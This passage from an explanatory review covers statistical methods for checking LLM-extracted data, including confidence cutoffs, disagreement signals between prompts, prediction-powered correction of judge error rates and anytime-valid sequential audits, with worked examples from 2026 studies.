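
A confidence cutoff may fail on a new type of document. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which covers insurance claims, a model's confidence was typically 0.85 to 0.95 for formal letters and 0.65 to 0.80 for phone transcripts and claimants' first statements. A cutoff calibrated only on letters may not catch the same share of errors in transcripts. It is safest to calibrate the cutoff separately for each type of document.

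The formula for the cutoff also needs enough labelled errors. The minimum is (1 − α) ÷ α, where α is the share of errors the cutoff may miss, so it needs at least six to catch 85% of errors, 19 to catch 95% and 99 to catch 99%. At Spider's error rate, 150 examples would contain about nine errors, too few to guarantee that the 1% setting would catch 99% of them, however well it worked. If errors are rare, say 1.5% of records, finding 19 takes about 1,270 random checks.

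Errors that cluster within documents make a calibration sample less informative, as they do in an audit. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) found that clustering roughly halved the effective size of a sample of values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts.

Gurram also set the error score and the cutoff using the same examples. The limit was 10% errors among accepted values, but the actual rate was 12.7%. Using separate examples lowered it to 9.2%. SCAPE partly repeats this mistake, because it ranks and chooses its cells on the same examples.

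ReDD aims to catch a certain share of the errors, while Gurram limits the share of accepted values that are wrong. In the nine-error example, about 1.3% of the unflagged records would be wrong. If 40% of the table had been wrong, the same cutoff would still catch 80% of the errors, but about 12% of the unflagged records would be wrong. Limiting the share of accepted values that are wrong can mean accepting very few. Gurram's strictest method, the only one whose assumptions allowed for clustering, accepted just 6% of the values.

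Dropped records are a more basic limit on using scores to choose what a person checks, because a missing row has no score. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example of a model that left out a whole subgroup of patients when extracting a clinical trial's results.

A schema helps catch missing values because it leaves an empty cell that a program can flag. Catching missing rows requires a list of source items. If the table starts with one row for every contract number in the folder, a dropped contract shows up as a row of blanks. Without such a list, a second extraction may reveal some missing rows, but not the ones that both extractions missed.

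### Disagreement as a warning sign

Users of closed models need confidence signals that don't depend on the model's internal states. Kumar (2026) compared several such signals in *Beyond Logprobs*, using values that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. About 27% of the values were wrong. The results below are AUCs, where an AUC is the chance that a random correct value gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

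| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.692 |
| Average probability the model gave its own tokens | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs of the same prompt | 0.744 |
| Agreement between two different prompts | 0.828 |
| All signals together, including scan quality | 0.928 |

One of the two prompts named a field and asked for its value, and the other told the model to scan the whole document and list the values it found. The model tended to invent values for absent fields with the first prompt and to miss inconspicuous values with the second. A value that appeared only with the first prompt was therefore suspicious, and repeating either prompt would not have revealed that.

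The comparison is slightly uneven because the last two rows used a classifier trained on 1,072 labelled values, while the first three used no training. A classifier trained on token probabilities alone scored 0.880, so training explains some of the gain. The test also had only 267 values, and Kumar works for a company that processes financial documents.

Chao and colleagues tried two of the simpler signals in place of SCAPE. On Spider, reviewing values that differed between repeated runs raised accuracy from 93.8% to 94.7%, and reviewing values with low stated confidence raised it to 95.6%. SCAPE-Hyb reached 99.0% with slightly fewer unnecessary flags. But the simpler signals used a fixed cutoff and might have done better with a calibrated one.

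Agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence that a value is right. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Terra generally agreed with each other more than with other models or with the human answer key. Disagreement doesn't always mean an error. Models and people both disagreed about whether erratic driving meant the police had stopped someone for suspected intoxication or for a traffic violation, and a clearer rule would fix that better than more checking.

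Flagging individual values is also better than flagging whole records. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, two LLM judges disagreed on about 10% of the individual entries they compared. But 405 of the 429 studies had at least one disagreement, so fully rereading every affected study would have saved little work compared with rereading them all.

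### Correcting a model's estimate of the error rate

A model can review every record and report an error rate, but its own mistakes will bias that figure. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of human checks to correct it:

corrected rate = model's rate for all records + (errors the person found − errors the model reported) ÷ sample size

Suppose an LLM judge reports errors in 2,400 of 10,000 records, or 24%. A person checks a random sample of 300 and finds errors in 60, while the judge reported errors in 75 of the same 300. The corrected rate is 24% + (60 − 75) ÷ 300 = 19%.

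The benefit depends on how often the judge and the person disagree. If they disagreed on 27 of the 300 records, the margin of error would be about ±3.3 percentage points, compared with ±4.5 for the human checks alone. When errors are rare, the correction can widen the margin. If 1.5% of records are wrong and the judge disagrees with the person on 3% of all records, the margin is about 40% wider than without the judge.

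In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested a related correction based on the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. They paired eight models as judges and test-takers on multiple-choice exams. Even under ideal assumptions, using a judge required fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text exam, and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

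The same paper found that an auditor can more safely use a model's stated confidence to define the groups in a stratified sample. The estimate is sound even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, because each group still gets its own random sample. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when labels were divided in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional stratification reduced the error only slightly, and equal allocation increased it.

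### Stopping an audit early

An auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates the interval after every check and stops when the result looks good, each recalculation adds another chance of being misled. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem by giving a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

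The calculation works like a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out an error rate of 5% or more, and starts with an imaginary £1. Before each random check, the auditor bets half the money that the row is correct, at odds that would be fair if exactly 5% of rows were wrong:

- If the row is correct, the money grows by 2.6% (0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95).
- If the row is wrong, the money halves.

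If the error rate is 5% or more, the auditor can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore stop and reject an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. This takes 116 consecutive correct rows, or 143 correct rows if one error turns up along the way. For a table with 1.5% errors, reaching £20 would take about 200 checks on average.

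In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine such bets with the verdicts of LLM judges. Their method is more likely to audit records whose human verdict is harder to predict. Each record has a known chance of selection, and the calculation gives more weight to audited records that had a lower chance. The interval therefore remains valid even if the judges are poor, though it assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of records doesn't change during the audit.

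In a simulation, this method needed 620 human labels on average to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with 880 for prediction-powered inference that could also stop early. But a random sample of 385, with its size fixed in advance, gives about the same width without any judges. Stopping early is most useful when the auditor only needs to know whether the error rate is above or below some limit.

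Gao and colleagues also tried auditing the records on which the judges disagreed most. This worked markedly worse for estimating a rate than choosing records at random, partly because judges can agree and still be wrong. A user who reviews disagreements to repair a table should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged records. Like an elusion test, this check estimates how many errors were left unflagged.
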